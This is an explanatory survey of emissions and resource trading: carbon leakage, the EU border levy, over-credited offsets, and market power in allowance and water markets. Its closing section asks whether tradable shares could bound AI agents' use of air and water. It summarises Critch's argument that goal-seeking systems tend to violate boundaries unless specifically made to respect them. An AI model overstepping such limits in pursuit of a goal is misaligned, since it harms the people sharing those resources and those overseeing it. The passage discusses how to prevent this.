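Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission to compare plants under the cap, plants in neighbouring Pennsylvania and Ohio, and plants too far away for the cap to affect. Coal plants under the cap generated less, and gas plants in the two neighbouring states generated more. *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), a conference version, estimated that the use of capped coal plants fell by 10 percentage points of their capacity,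 while the use of gas plants rose by 12 points in Pennsylvania and 6 in Ohio.

Citing Fell and Maniloff, *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025) reports that the cap cut emissions inside the capped region by 8.8 million tons. Of this, 4.5 million tons leaked to Pennsylvania and Ohio, a leakage rate of about 51%. The rate would have been much higher without the switch from coal to gas.

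The program's own monitoring seems more reassuring, but its comparison with earlier years can't rule out leakage. RGGI reports that emissions from uncapped generators serving the region were 0.5% lower in 2011–2013 than in 2006–2008. Cheap gas was replacing coal across the eastern United States at the time, so these emissions might have fallen further without the cap.

Models for later years predict even higher rates. CELP (2021), an energy policy centre at Penn State, estimated that if Pennsylvania joined, increases in other states would offset 86% of its cuts. In 2026 Maryland's legislature received modelling by the consultancy TCR in which the cap raises emissions across the wider grid by 2.9 million tons in a year, because efficient gas plants in New Jersey lose business to coal plants further west that need no allowances. With New Jersey outside the program, the increase is 0.2 million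 tons. This is a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible because once the capped states have closed most of their coal plants, their remaining plants may be cleaner than the uncapped plants that replace their output.

### Free allocation as protection

Measured leakage in Europe is probably lower than predicted partly because models and measurements cover different effects. Models can include the fall in world fuel prices, but studies that compare capped companies with uncapped ones miss it because cheaper fuel affects both groups. Most of the measurements also come from years when allowances were cheap, and factories take decades to wear out and be replaced elsewhere.

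Another reason is that most European manufacturers got their allowances free in the years these studies cover, while in many models companies pay for every tonne. The north-eastern American states auction nearly all their allowances, and leakage there was large even when an allowance cost only a few dollars.

However, free allowances don't automatically keep production at home. In Montgomery's proof, a fixed gift of allowances makes a plant's owner richer but doesn't change how the plant operates. Suppose a European steelworks can make a tonne of steel for €500 before carbon costs, emitting 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An allowance costs €75, and foreign steel made with the same emissions sells in Europe for €600.

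| Policy | Cost of European steel | Price of foreign steel |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks buys all its allowances | €650 | €600 |
| Free allowances it keeps even if it stops production | €650 | €600 |
| 1.6 free allowances for each tonne of steel it makes | €530 | €600 |
| Steelworks buys all its allowances, and importers pay the same carbon price | €650 | €750 |

In the second row, the steelworks could close, sell its allowances and leave its customers to import. The EU avoids this by tying free allowances to production. It multiplies a plant's output by a benchmark based on the cleanest plants in the industry, adjusts the allocation when output changes substantially, and ends it when the plant closes. The steelworks still saves €75 for every tonne it stops emitting, so it has good reason to cut emissions. But steel stays cheap, so builders have little reason to use less of it or switch to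 timber.

### The EU's border levy

The EU is gradually replacing these free allowances with a levy on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) explains that the levy is meant to make importers face carbon costs similar to those of EU producers. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023. The charge applies to goods imported from 1 January 2026, but the certificates importers need are not due to go on sale until February 2027.

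For each tonne of goods, the calculation is roughly:

levy = (emissions − deduction for free allocation) × allowance price − carbon price paid abroad

The deduction gives importers the same relief as EU producers, who in 2026 still get 97.5% of their benchmark allowances free. For the foreign steel in the table, the levy in 2026 is (2 − 0.975 × 1.6) × €75, or €33 a tonne. Under current law, free allocation for these sectors ends in 2034, when the levy would be the full €150. If the exporting country charged €10 a tonne of carbon dioxide, that would fall to €130. Importers without verified figures from the factory have to use default emissions, which the EU deliberately sets high.

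In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting these sectors keep some free allowances until 2038, according to S&P Global (2026). It also proposed €6 billion of extra free allowances for industry in 2026–2030. After 2030 companies would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions in Europe, which would make it less attractive to take the allowances and spend the money elsewhere. But if importers keep a matching deduction, ending free allocation later would also keep the levy smaller in the meantime, giving foreign producers less reason to become cleaner.

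Exporting countries object to the levy more fundamentally. India and China call it a trade barrier, and Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Poorer countries also argue that the climate treaties let them cut emissions more slowly because they did less to cause the problem, while the levy charges them Europe's price. The EU answers that it charges its own producers too, and that countries can keep the money by pricing carbon themselves. This is a fair answer to the accusation of protectionism, as long as the deductions match, but a weaker one to the objection about poorer countries, especially for small exporters that can't afford to have their emissions verified.

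Coster and colleagues simulated a carbon price of €100 with and without the levy. The EU system alone cut the emissions from making French manufacturers' inputs by 0.42%. Firms switched to inputs that the system doesn't regulate, but they also bought more regulated goods from outside the system, and this leakage offset part of the gain. Adding the levy reversed the leakage and increased the cut to 3.07%, but manufactured goods rose in price by 1.42% instead of 0.87%. The model covers only France and holds total spending on inputs fixed, so it can't predict the effect on world emissions.

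Some activity can still move outside the cap despite the levy. A foreign company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. European exporters get no refund, so the steelworks that pays €150 for allowances would struggle to compete in a country where steel sells for €600. The levy also can't stop other countries from burning the fuel that Europe no longer buys.

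Adding countries to the cap reduces leakage through more of these routes at once. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost five percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

### From firms to households

Emissions can leak within a country too. If a cap covers only companies, they buy less fossil fuel, its price falls, and households burn more. Sarkis (2026), in *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, finds this effect in a model of a closed economy, where nothing can move abroad. When the cap tightens gradually, people in the model are still better off if it covers only companies than if it covers everyone, because households keep more of their heating and transport. Companies have to make deeper cuts to reach the same total.

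Households may also switch from electric heating to gas. Power stations pass on the cost of their allowances, which makes electric heating more expensive, while a home gas boiler needs no allowance. The EU's planned allowance market for heating and road fuel would remove much of gas's advantage.

### From one fishery to another

Fishing boats can move to other fisheries when their own gets quotas. In 2010 regulators in New England gave 17 groups of fishermen, called sectors, shares of the total allowable catch of cod, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish. A sector's members could let the most efficient boats catch the group's fish, which left the other boats free to fish elsewhere.

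Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014), in *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, looked for these boats in the neighbouring Mid-Atlantic fisheries. They used landings from 2006 to 2011 and compared sector members with Mid-Atlantic fishermen who had never landed the New England species. On average, a member who had stopped fishing their own New England share landed 1,296 pounds more Mid-Atlantic fish per four-month period than they otherwise would have. Across all members, active or idle, the value of the average member's Mid-Atlantic catch rose by $5,050 per period.

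The value of the idle members' catch did not clearly rise, and the increase in pounds caught by all members failed a check for the same effect before the program began. In the version published in 2016, Cunningham and colleagues found leakage mainly where boats could use similar gear and sell the fish to similar buyers.

If the Mid-Atlantic fisheries kept to their own TACs, the newcomers did not increase the total catch, but they took fish that local crews would have caught or made those crews spend more to catch their fish. Alaska has tried to prevent this with "sideboard" limits, which hold boats from a quota fishery to their past share of the catch in other fisheries. The Mid-Atlantic council knew the New England program was coming but chose not to set such limits.

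### From rivers to groundwater and floodwater

The Murray-Darling cap of 1995 limited what farms took from rivers but not what they pumped from the ground. Rivers and groundwater are often connected, so a well near a river can draw in water that would otherwise have stayed in the river or seeped into it. CSIRO estimated in 2008 that about a quarter of the Basin's groundwater use would eventually come out of its rivers. At that rate, if a farm takes 10 megalitres less from the river and pumps 10 more from the ground, the river eventually gains only 7.5 megalitres, a leakage rate of 25%. The loss can take decades to appear, by which time the farm may have planted an orchard that depends on the well.

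The 2012 Basin Plan limited groundwater too, but set the total well above what people were pumping. Farmers also pump more groundwater during droughts, so it is hard to say how much of the pumping the river cap caused.

Floodplain harvesting is another way around a limit on river use. The limits were supposed to include it, but New South Wales began to license it only in 2022. Some of the floodwater would have evaporated or soaked into the ground anyway, so capturing a megalitre behind a farm's bank reduces the river's flow by less than a megalitre. A single limit on river water, groundwater and floodwater would remove the incentive to switch between them, but only if farms had meters on all three.

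## Offset credits and invented reductions

Many carbon markets let companies emit more than the cap if they pay for cuts outside it. Each offset credit stands for one tonne cut, and a company can hand it in instead of an allowance. A project such as a wind farm in India or a protected forest in Peru earns credits by this formula:

credits = baseline − actual emissions

If a factory would have emitted 50 tonnes without the project, its baseline should be 50. If it emits 30 with the project, it earns 20 credits, minus any leakage. An inspector can measure the 30 tonnes, but the 50 can only be estimated because the factory did change its equipment.

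A company that buys credits only needs the regulator to accept them, so unlike buyers in most trades, it has little reason to complain if the seller delivers too little. If the factory claims a baseline of 70 tonnes, it has 40 credits to sell instead of 20, and the extra supply makes credits cheaper, so both seller and buyer gain. The project also usually chooses and pays the auditor who checks the baseline.

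### What a false credit does to a cap

Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes and companies also use 10 credits, so they emit 110. Total emissions then depend on how many tonnes the projects really cut.

| Real cuts behind the 10 credits | Emissions under the cap | Total compared with allowing no credits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 110 tonnes | 2 tonnes lower |
| 10 tonnes | 110 tonnes | the same |
| 4 tonnes | 110 tonnes | 6 tonnes higher |
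| 0 tonnes | 110 tonnes | 10 tonnes higher |

Even perfect credits only make the cap cheaper to meet. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* that false credits do more harm than a wasted subsidy. A government that subsidises a wind farm the developer would have built anyway loses money, but a credit for the same wind farm also lets a polluter elsewhere emit another tonne.

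### Refrigerant factories

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave credits to projects in developing countries. By 2015 about a third of its credits had gone to 19 projects that destroyed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22.

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 2.34 million credits. If the factory runs its equipment so that 300 tonnes form instead, it earns 3.51 million. At €10 a credit, the extra 100 tonnes bring in €11.7 million a year, while an incinerator cost about $13.6 million to install.

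Some factories seem to have responded to this incentive. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used the projects' own data and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it. One plant sharply reduced or even stopped refrigerant production once it had reached the limit for credits.

Munnings and colleagues reply that critics counted the errors in only one direction. Parts of the baseline rules were cautious, so factories also destroyed gas without getting credits for it. In their central estimate for 12 projects in China and Mexico, about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 earned credits that it shouldn't have, and factories destroyed about the same amount for no credit. Under other assumptions about what the factories would have done without the CDM, the estimated effect of the same projects ranges from a rise in world emissions of about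 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a fall of 503 million, even though these factories had good records of what they produced.

The EU and New Zealand eventually banned these credits. Munnings and colleagues think the bans were probably unjustified, though they agree that paying for the incinerators directly would be more cost-effective.

### Wind farms in India

To earn credits, a wind farm's developer had to show that the project needed them. If investors wanted a return of 12%, for example, and the developer forecast 11% without credits and 13% with them, the project passed. A developer who privately expected 12.5% without credits could still pass by forecasting slightly less wind.

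Calel and colleagues looked for wind farms that clearly didn't need the money from offset credits. They found 1,346 farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, 476 of which had registered for credits, and compared those built in the same state and year. If a farm with credits was larger, windier and closer to the grid than one built without them, they concluded that it would very likely have been built without them too. In 2011, for instance, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi got credits, while a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away was built without them, despite having less wind and a longer connection to the grid.

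They found 257 such farms, which received 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If polluters used all of those credits, world emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. This share is a minimum, because the method catches only the most obvious cases. A lottery would have given these farms fewer credits, probably because Indian officials favoured big projects in good locations, which were also the most profitable.

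The developers without credits may have had some hidden advantage, such as cheap land or loans. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages and among similar developers, and concluded that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it matched the pattern of credits almost perfectly. The other farms could also have encouraged further building, but they would have needed to save 2.12 tonnes per credit to make up for the false ones.

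### Forests in California

California gives a forest owner credits at the start of a project if the land holds more carbon than the owner says it would hold, on average, over the next 100 years without the project. Owners can't claim they would have cut the forest below the regional average for its broad type. This rule was meant to stop exaggerated claims, but nearly all owners claimed they would have cut to about that level.

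The official averages combine different kinds of forest. Suppose an acre holds 170 tonnes and the official average is 100, so the acre earns 70 credits. If forests with the same mix of trees actually average 130 tonnes, it should earn only 40. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, recalculated the average for each of 65 projects using government surveys of similar forests. They estimated that 30 million of 102 million credits, or 29%, were excessive. They didn't test whether the owners would have cut down their trees without the credits, so the true figure could be much higher.

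Owners could benefit from this without lying by enrolling land that naturally held more carbon than the average. A uniform baseline is harder to manipulate than one the owner writes, but it attracts projects that would receive too many credits under it.

### Tropical forests

Projects that protect tropical forests earn credits based on predictions of how much forest people would otherwise have cleared. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compares 26 project sites in six countries with similar unprotected areas. For each site, the researchers combined several areas to match its past deforestation, then compared deforestation after the project began. Only six sites showed evidence of less clearing. The 18 projects with enough data were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.5 million,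 or 6%, represented real emission reductions.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for the mapping company Space Intelligence, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, the largest certifier of credits, but some of their objections are serious. The study compared a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with four areas, three of them in savanna. Its satellite map also missed a lot of clearing. In one study of drier African woodland, the map detected 19% of real clearing and wrongly marked 8% of standing forest as cleared. At those rates, it would show only 11% of the forest a project saved, compared with about 83% in wet forest.

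They also found calculation errors, one of which was using the number of credits projects had expected instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting these errors raises the share of credits backed by real reductions only from about 6% to 10%, so the rest of their case depends on the map and the comparison areas.

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six of the projects seem to have reduced deforestation, though the effect was statistically clear for only 12. Together, the 44 projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about four. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed too little.

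Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellites. Inside 36 project areas, an EU dataset showed more deforestation than the projects' own maps, a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. West and colleagues used a different map, so this comparison doesn't answer every criticism of their study. But evaluations based on the EU data also found over-crediting, so a poor map can't be the general explanation. More likely causes are badly chosen reference areas and forecasts that predicted too much clearing. One project in Peru was on average more than 25 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, while the reference area used to set its baseline was under 14 hours away and already had less forest.

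According to Third World Network, Verra disputed newspaper reports that many of its credits were worthless and questioned the reports' method, but accepted that its rules could improve. In November 2023 it took over setting baselines from the projects. A more recent study found that 19% of forest projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. iDiv, a German research centre, reports that the researchers still want to fix forest credits rather than abandon them, because many of the weaker projects did some good.

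### How many credits are real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They estimated that 812 million of the projects' 972 million credits (about 84%) did not represent real emission cuts.

| Project type | Credits backed by real cuts | A main problem |
|---|---|---|
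| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | factories made extra gas to destroy |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | baselines predicted too much clearing |
| Destruction of SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% | factories made far more gas than normal |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | weak data on stove use and fuel saved |
| Chinese wind farms | no clear effect | farms seemed viable without credits |
| US forest management | no clear effect | owners enrolled land they already cut less |

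Probst and colleagues count "no clear effect" as zero, which may make their 16% estimate too low, since a study can miss a small effect. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out forests that later burn and cuts that two projects both claim, and counting these would lower it. It covers only about a fifth of all credits ever issued, so it may not hold for other kinds of project, such as landfill projects.

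### Remedies and their limits

A cautious baseline reduces the number of false credits. If a factory's emissions without the project would have been between 40 and 60 tonnes, the certifier can use 40. Refrigerant factories joined under fairly cautious rules because destroying the gas cost them little, but a project with higher costs might drop out.

Regulators could also discount credits. If only 40% of credits represent real cuts, they could require 2.5 credits for each extra tonne emitted. But if a real cut costs €20 per tonne, a buyer would have to pay €50 to cover one tonne with real credits, while a project that changes nothing could still afford to sell its credits at almost any price. The discount would therefore drive out real projects first, and the share of real credits would fall below 40%.

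A fire can also release forest carbon that has already earned credits, so certifiers hold back some credits as a reserve. Probst and colleagues cite a study which found that 57 forest projects had received 26.5% more credits than they should have, given the risks.

Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing a forest with similar unprotected land by satellite. This would avoid forecasts and take account of changes such as a new road or a fall in beef prices. It would also make a project's income less predictable, and good comparison land may be hard to find. West and colleagues warn that someone could damage the comparison land on purpose to make a project look better. Verra's new method starts from average past deforestation across a region, which stops projects from choosing a convenient reference area but still assumes the future will resemble the past.

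The strictest option is to accept only durable removals, such as carbon dioxide taken from the air by machine and stored underground. Hardly anyone would do this without payment, so the baseline is close to zero, and meters can measure most of the other quantities needed to calculate the credit. The removals that the EU plans to buy within Europe include carbon captured from burning plant material, for which the baseline still depends on what would otherwise have happened to the plants. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that detailed rules on liability and escaped carbon are still to come. Durable removals are also expensive, which defeats much of the purpose of offsets.

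### The Paris mechanism and the EU's plan

The CDM no longer accepts new projects, and the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism is replacing it. A UN body approves the methods, which must set baselines below business as usual. The rules also require at least 2% of new credits to be cancelled, so that trading lowers total emissions slightly. That share is far smaller than the errors Probst and colleagues found, so whether the credits represent real reductions will depend almost entirely on the baselines. VoxDev warns that the Paris system and newer Chinese and Indian schemes allow offsets under rules similar to the CDM's. Governments also agreed in 2021 to admit credits from approved CDM projects, an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth.

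The EU plans to use credits from the Paris system. ICAP reports that under the Commission's proposal, a public facility would buy up to 260 million tonnes of international credits between 2036 and 2040, using money from auctioning the same number of allowances. Companies wouldn't hand in credits directly, as they once did. If only 40% of the credits represented real reductions, 156 million tonnes of emissions would have no matching cut abroad.

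The Commission would have to report on the market by January 2033. If good credits were too scarce or too expensive, the cap would fall faster from 2036, and the unused allowances would fund cleaner industry. This is a sensible safeguard, but the Commission would have to judge the market three years before the purchases begin. Researchers exposed many of the CDM's false credits only after companies had used them. A government that wants a looser cap will also have a reason to find the credits good enough.

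Dwyer reports several criticisms of the proposal. The environmental group Bellona wants credits only as a "strategic last resort reserve", an emissions trading association wants a pilot from 2031, and BusinessEurope, an industry lobby, complains that the role of credits is uncertain.

Better rules can remove the worst exaggerations, but they can't make a baseline observable, because a credit counts emissions that did not happen. Allowances count actual emissions, so an inspector can test a doubtful smokestack reading against another instrument. Credits can't be checked this way. When two research teams assessed the same 26 forest projects, one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and they often disagreed about which projects had done well.

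## Market power and hoarding

Montgomery's proof that trading meets a cap at the lowest cost assumes that no firm is large enough to move the price. But four companies received 43% of the American sulfur allowances for 1995–99. Under a fixed cap, a dominant firm makes the cuts more expensive without raising total emissions. However, high prices can lead a government to loosen the cap.

### A large seller and a large buyer

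Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a market in which one large firm can influence the price. In the two-plant example, Plant A can represent the large firm and Plant B a group of small plants with the same combined costs. Limiting emissions to 120 tonnes costs least when A emits 40 tonnes and the small plants emit 80, at an allowance price of €60.

If A gets 60 free allowances, it has 20 to spare. But each extra sale lowers the price of all the others, so A profits most by selling only about 11. The small plants then have to cut 29 tonnes instead of 20. If A gets only 20 allowances, it has to buy more, and it holds down the price by buying 11 instead of 20 and cutting more of its own emissions.

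| Free allowances for A | A's trade | Price | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | buys 11 | €34 | €2,547 |
| 40 | none | €60 | €2,400 |
| 60 | sells 11 | €86 | €2,547 |

Emissions are 120 tonnes in every row, but the first allocation now affects the cost. A regulator could solve this by giving A exactly 40 allowances. But Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, points out that regulators rarely know enough to do this, and that politics would interfere even if they did.

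An auction doesn't necessarily help, because a large buyer can bid low, or skip the auction and buy from the small firms afterwards. Montero's solution is to refund part of each firm's payment, so that it pays only what its allowances would have been worth to the other firms. If the regulator auctioned all 120 allowances, A would pay €2,400 for its 40. Those 40 would have saved the small plants only €600, so A would get €1,800 back and would gain nothing by understating its demand.

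Banking helps a large seller more than a large buyer. The seller can release its stock slowly over many years. The buyer struggles to keep prices down because small firms hold on to their allowances, knowing it will need more later. In one of Montero's examples, giving one firm the whole initial stock raises the starting price by 55% and total costs by 28%, while giving it none lowers the starting price by only about 4% and raises costs by 7%.

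The four big sulfur companies bought heavily from 2000, which left them in a weaker position to influence prices. Large buyers also sold more than a million allowances each, which makes little sense for a company trying to hold down the price. Montero reports no sign of market power in sulfur trading, though the studies did not compare prices with companies' actual costs of cutting emissions.

### Buyers who profit from high prices

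A firm may also manipulate the allowance market to earn more from its own product. Misiolek and Elder argued in 1989 that a large firm might buy extra allowances to raise its rivals' costs and take their customers. A power company can gain even without taking customers, because expensive allowances raise the price of all the electricity it sells.

*Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann, 2015) shows how much a large electricity producer could gain from a higher allowance price. Between 2005 and 2007, the German company RWE emitted 443 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and received 414 million free allowances. A €1 rise in the allowance price would therefore have cost it about €29 million. But if that rise increased the electricity price by €0.70 per megawatt-hour, Hintermann's central assumption, RWE would have earned about €459 million more on the 656 million megawatt-hours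 it generated. Even if RWE had received exactly the allowances it needed, as in Hahn's solution, it would still have gained from a higher allowance price.

The ten largest European power companies all stood to gain in this way. To find out whether any had tried to, Hintermann looked for companies that held more allowances than they needed for the whole of 2005–2007. Companies couldn't bank allowances for use after 2007, so they had no ordinary reason to keep a surplus. Six of the ten held such a surplus at some point.

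RWE, E.ON and EdF were still adding allowances in the final months, whereas speculators would have sold before the end. E.ON and EdF may have been insuring themselves against unexpectedly high emissions, but RWE and Vattenfall held more allowances than even a cautious forecast required. Hintermann considers manipulation likely for RWE and Vattenfall and possible for the other four companies, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

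This evidence is only suggestive. RWE's final surplus was 11 million allowances, about 2.5% of its emissions, and a company new to the market could easily misjudge by that much. But large buyers could probably move the early market more than their size suggests, because by April 2006, installations that had traded at least once held only about half of the allowances.

### Los Angeles in the power crisis

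In 1994 the air regulator for the Los Angeles area opened a market called RECLAIM for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Each credit allowed one pound of emissions in a particular 12-month period. Credits were so plentiful at first that few companies installed pollution controls. The supply shrank every year, and in 1999, just before California ran short of electricity, it fell to about the level of actual emissions.

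Old gas-fired plants then ran at high output to meet demand. Power producers had about 14% of the credits for 2000 but bought 67% of the credits that expired that December and were sold for a price, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). The average price of credits for 2000 rose from $4,284 a ton in 1999 to over $45,000 in 2000. The price peaked at $124,000 in February 2001, according to South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003).

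Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, suspect that some power companies welcomed high credit prices. Suppose a credit costs $20 a pound. The owner of a dirty plant that emits 5 pounds per megawatt-hour can justify asking $100 more for each megawatt-hour. Credits add only $2 to the costs of a clean plant that emits 0.1 pounds, and nothing to those of a plant outside Los Angeles. If the dirty plant sets the market price, all three receive the extra $100. A company that owns all three might therefore be willing to overpay for the few credits the dirty plant needs.

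In data on 1,792 purchases, companies with plants both inside and outside the Los Angeles area paid 21–27% more than other buyers for credits for the year 2000, and 25–30% more for 2001. They had not paid more for credits for earlier years. Power companies' bids also reflected the full cost of gas but only part of the cost of credits, as if the companies did not consider credits entirely a real expense. Plants in the area also ran more than a model of a competitive market predicted.

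Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive". Some Los Angeles plants may have had to run because power lines couldn't bring in enough electricity from elsewhere. Montero suggests that power companies in a hurry may simply have had less bargaining power, though this wouldn't explain their bids. A premium of 30% also can't account for a tenfold rise in price. There was a real shortage, which manipulation may have made worse. Emissions in 2000 exceeded the total allocation by more than 5%, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002).

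The shortage soon became a political problem. In November 2000 the power company AES shut down 2,000 megawatts of capacity because of air pollution problems, after one plant exceeded its limit by 340 tons (de Rouffignac, 2000, *AES shuts down 2,000 Mw in California until June 2001*). *Smog Plan Altered to Aid Power Plants*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that President Bush, Republican leaders and power producers were blaming environmental rules for worsening the crisis.

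In May 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market and ordered them to install pollution controls. Under the terms in South Coast AQMD's *Adopt Proposed Changes to RECLAIM* (2001), plants could exceed their allocations if they paid $7.50 a pound, or $15,000 a ton, about a third of the average price in 2000. The regulator would spend the money on cutting pollution elsewhere, such as from boats, and reduce the plants' later allocations by any amount it couldn't offset.

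By March 2002, sellers were offering credits for less than $3 a pound. Emissions in 2001 exceeded the cap by only 28 tons, according to South Coast AQMD (2003). The change probably did little lasting harm to the air, because most power plants installed controls and the regulator had arranged to recover the excess. Still, for a time the plants that had put the most pressure on the cap faced a price on their emissions instead of a firm limit.

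### Companies that rarely trade

A market can also work badly because too few companies take part. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, studied 2.8 million EU registry records from 2005 to September 2022. In an average year, 37% of the companies that had to surrender allowances didn't trade, though the share fell to about 23% after 2020. The 37% figure is probably too high, because a subsidiary counts as inactive even if another company in its group trades on its behalf.

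Many of those that did trade waited until April, when allowances were due. Their net purchases that month were nearly 18 times as large as in a typical month. Since 2008, allowance prices have risen by an average of about 9% in April. This shouldn't happen in a frictionless market, because traders would buy in March to profit from the rise.

Borri and colleagues estimate that late buyers pay an extra €237 million a year. In their model, splitting companies into four groups with different deadlines lowers this to €140 million without changing the cap. The EU has since moved its single deadline to September, which probably shifted the late buying too.

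### Tax fraud and speculation

The largest known crime in the EU carbon market was tax fraud. A trader could buy €1 million of allowances from another EU country without paying value added tax, sell them at home for €1 million plus €200,000 in tax, and disappear with the tax. The buyer then reclaimed the €200,000 from a government that had never received it. In December 2009 the EU police agency Europol estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months, and that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries.

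Governments ended most of the tax fraud by changing who pays the tax, so that the seller never handles it. The fraud cost taxpayers a lot of money and made the market look far busier than it was, but it didn't raise the cap, because the allowances were genuine.

Politicians have more often blamed speculators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, investigated after prices rose sharply in 2021, and in 2022 it reported no major problems. In 2024 it reported that ten participants had bought about 90% of the allowances sold at auction. Such concentration needs watching, but a few large buyers can be serving hundreds of small ones. Many companies prefer to buy from banks and other traders, which get their allowances at auction.

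### Conduct rules for water

Farmers in the Murray-Darling Basin made similar accusations against investors during the drought of the late 2010s. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reported in 2021 that the water market, worth about A$1.8 billion a year, had very few rules on how traders behaved. Brokers could have undisclosed conflicts of interest, and nobody was clearly responsible for catching manipulation. The ACCC did not find that investors had used market power to drive up prices, but trading records were so poor that this is only weak evidence that they hadn't.

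The Restoring Our Rivers Act of 2023 banned market manipulation and strengthened the rules against insider trading. Someone who knows that the state is about to raise allocations from 30% to 40%, for example, can profit by selling water before the price falls. Since July 2025, brokers and trading platforms have also had to follow a code with rules on conflicts of interest and clients' money. These rules make trading fairer, but they don't limit how much water farms take.

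### Hoarding, banking and retirement

Someone who keeps an allowance may be banking it, hoarding it or planning to retire it. A company that banks takes the price as given and saves allowances it expects to need or sell later. A hoarder holds them back to push up the price. A group that retires allowances buys them so that nobody can ever use them.

| What happens to 10 allowances | Emissions allowed under a fixed cap |
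|---|---|
| A company banks them and uses them later | same total, 10 tonnes later |
| A company hoards them and later sells them | same total, 10 tonnes later |
| A company hoards them until they expire | 10 tonnes lower |
| A group retires them | 10 tonnes lower |

The last two rows assume that somebody would otherwise have used the allowances. Retiring a few has no effect when a large surplus will expire anyway, as in the EU in 2007.

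Hintermann's test stops working once allowances no longer expire, because banking and hoarding look the same in a registry. A ban on banking would make hoarding easier to spot but would also bring back the price collapses and spikes that banking smooths out. Limits on how much one company may hold, like those on fishing quota in Iceland and Alaska, are probably a better safeguard.

The table is harder to apply to the EU, because the EU's reserve withholds more allowances from auction when more are in circulation. Hoarding can therefore tighten the EU cap if the reserve later cancels the allowances it withheld. For the same reason, a group that wants to reduce emissions may achieve more by holding its allowances for several years before cancelling them.

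### When manipulation can loosen a cap

If the number of allowances is fixed, one company could own them all without raising total emissions. Manipulation threatens the cap when a higher price leads the authority to issue more allowances. Under a price ceiling this happens automatically, so a firm that profits from expensive electricity could raise both the allowance price and total emissions.

Without a ceiling, the same thing can happen through politics. An angry public won't wait for economists to work out how much of a price rise comes from manipulation, and Kolstad and Wolak published their evidence two years after the Los Angeles regulator had changed the rules. They proposed regular, anonymous trading at a single price, so that a buyer who wanted to overpay would have to raise the price for everyone. The regulator instead required companies to report trades promptly and name both buyer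 and seller. Either reform would help a government distinguish manipulation from a real shortage before deciding whether to loosen the cap.

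## Could tradable shares give an AI a definite limit?

An AI agent that runs a factory or a farm will use air and water that nobody owns, perhaps alongside thousands of other agents. Some AI safety researchers want such systems to respect boundaries, but shared air and water have no obvious ones. A tradable share might set a limit on each agent's use.

### Boundaries and the problem of clean air

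In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a living system as having an inside and a boundary that approximately separates that inside, causally, from its surroundings. Part of the boundary carries influence inwards, as the senses do, and part carries it outwards, as muscles do. Critch measures how well the boundary holds by how much information crosses it by any other route. A crossing is not a violation if it fits the system's own way of making decisions, as when two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA.

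Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, argues that systems that search hard for the best way to reach a goal tend to violate boundaries unless something specifically makes them respect them. Critch would rather build on boundaries than on people's preferences, because outsiders can often observe a boundary directly but can only infer a preference from behaviour.

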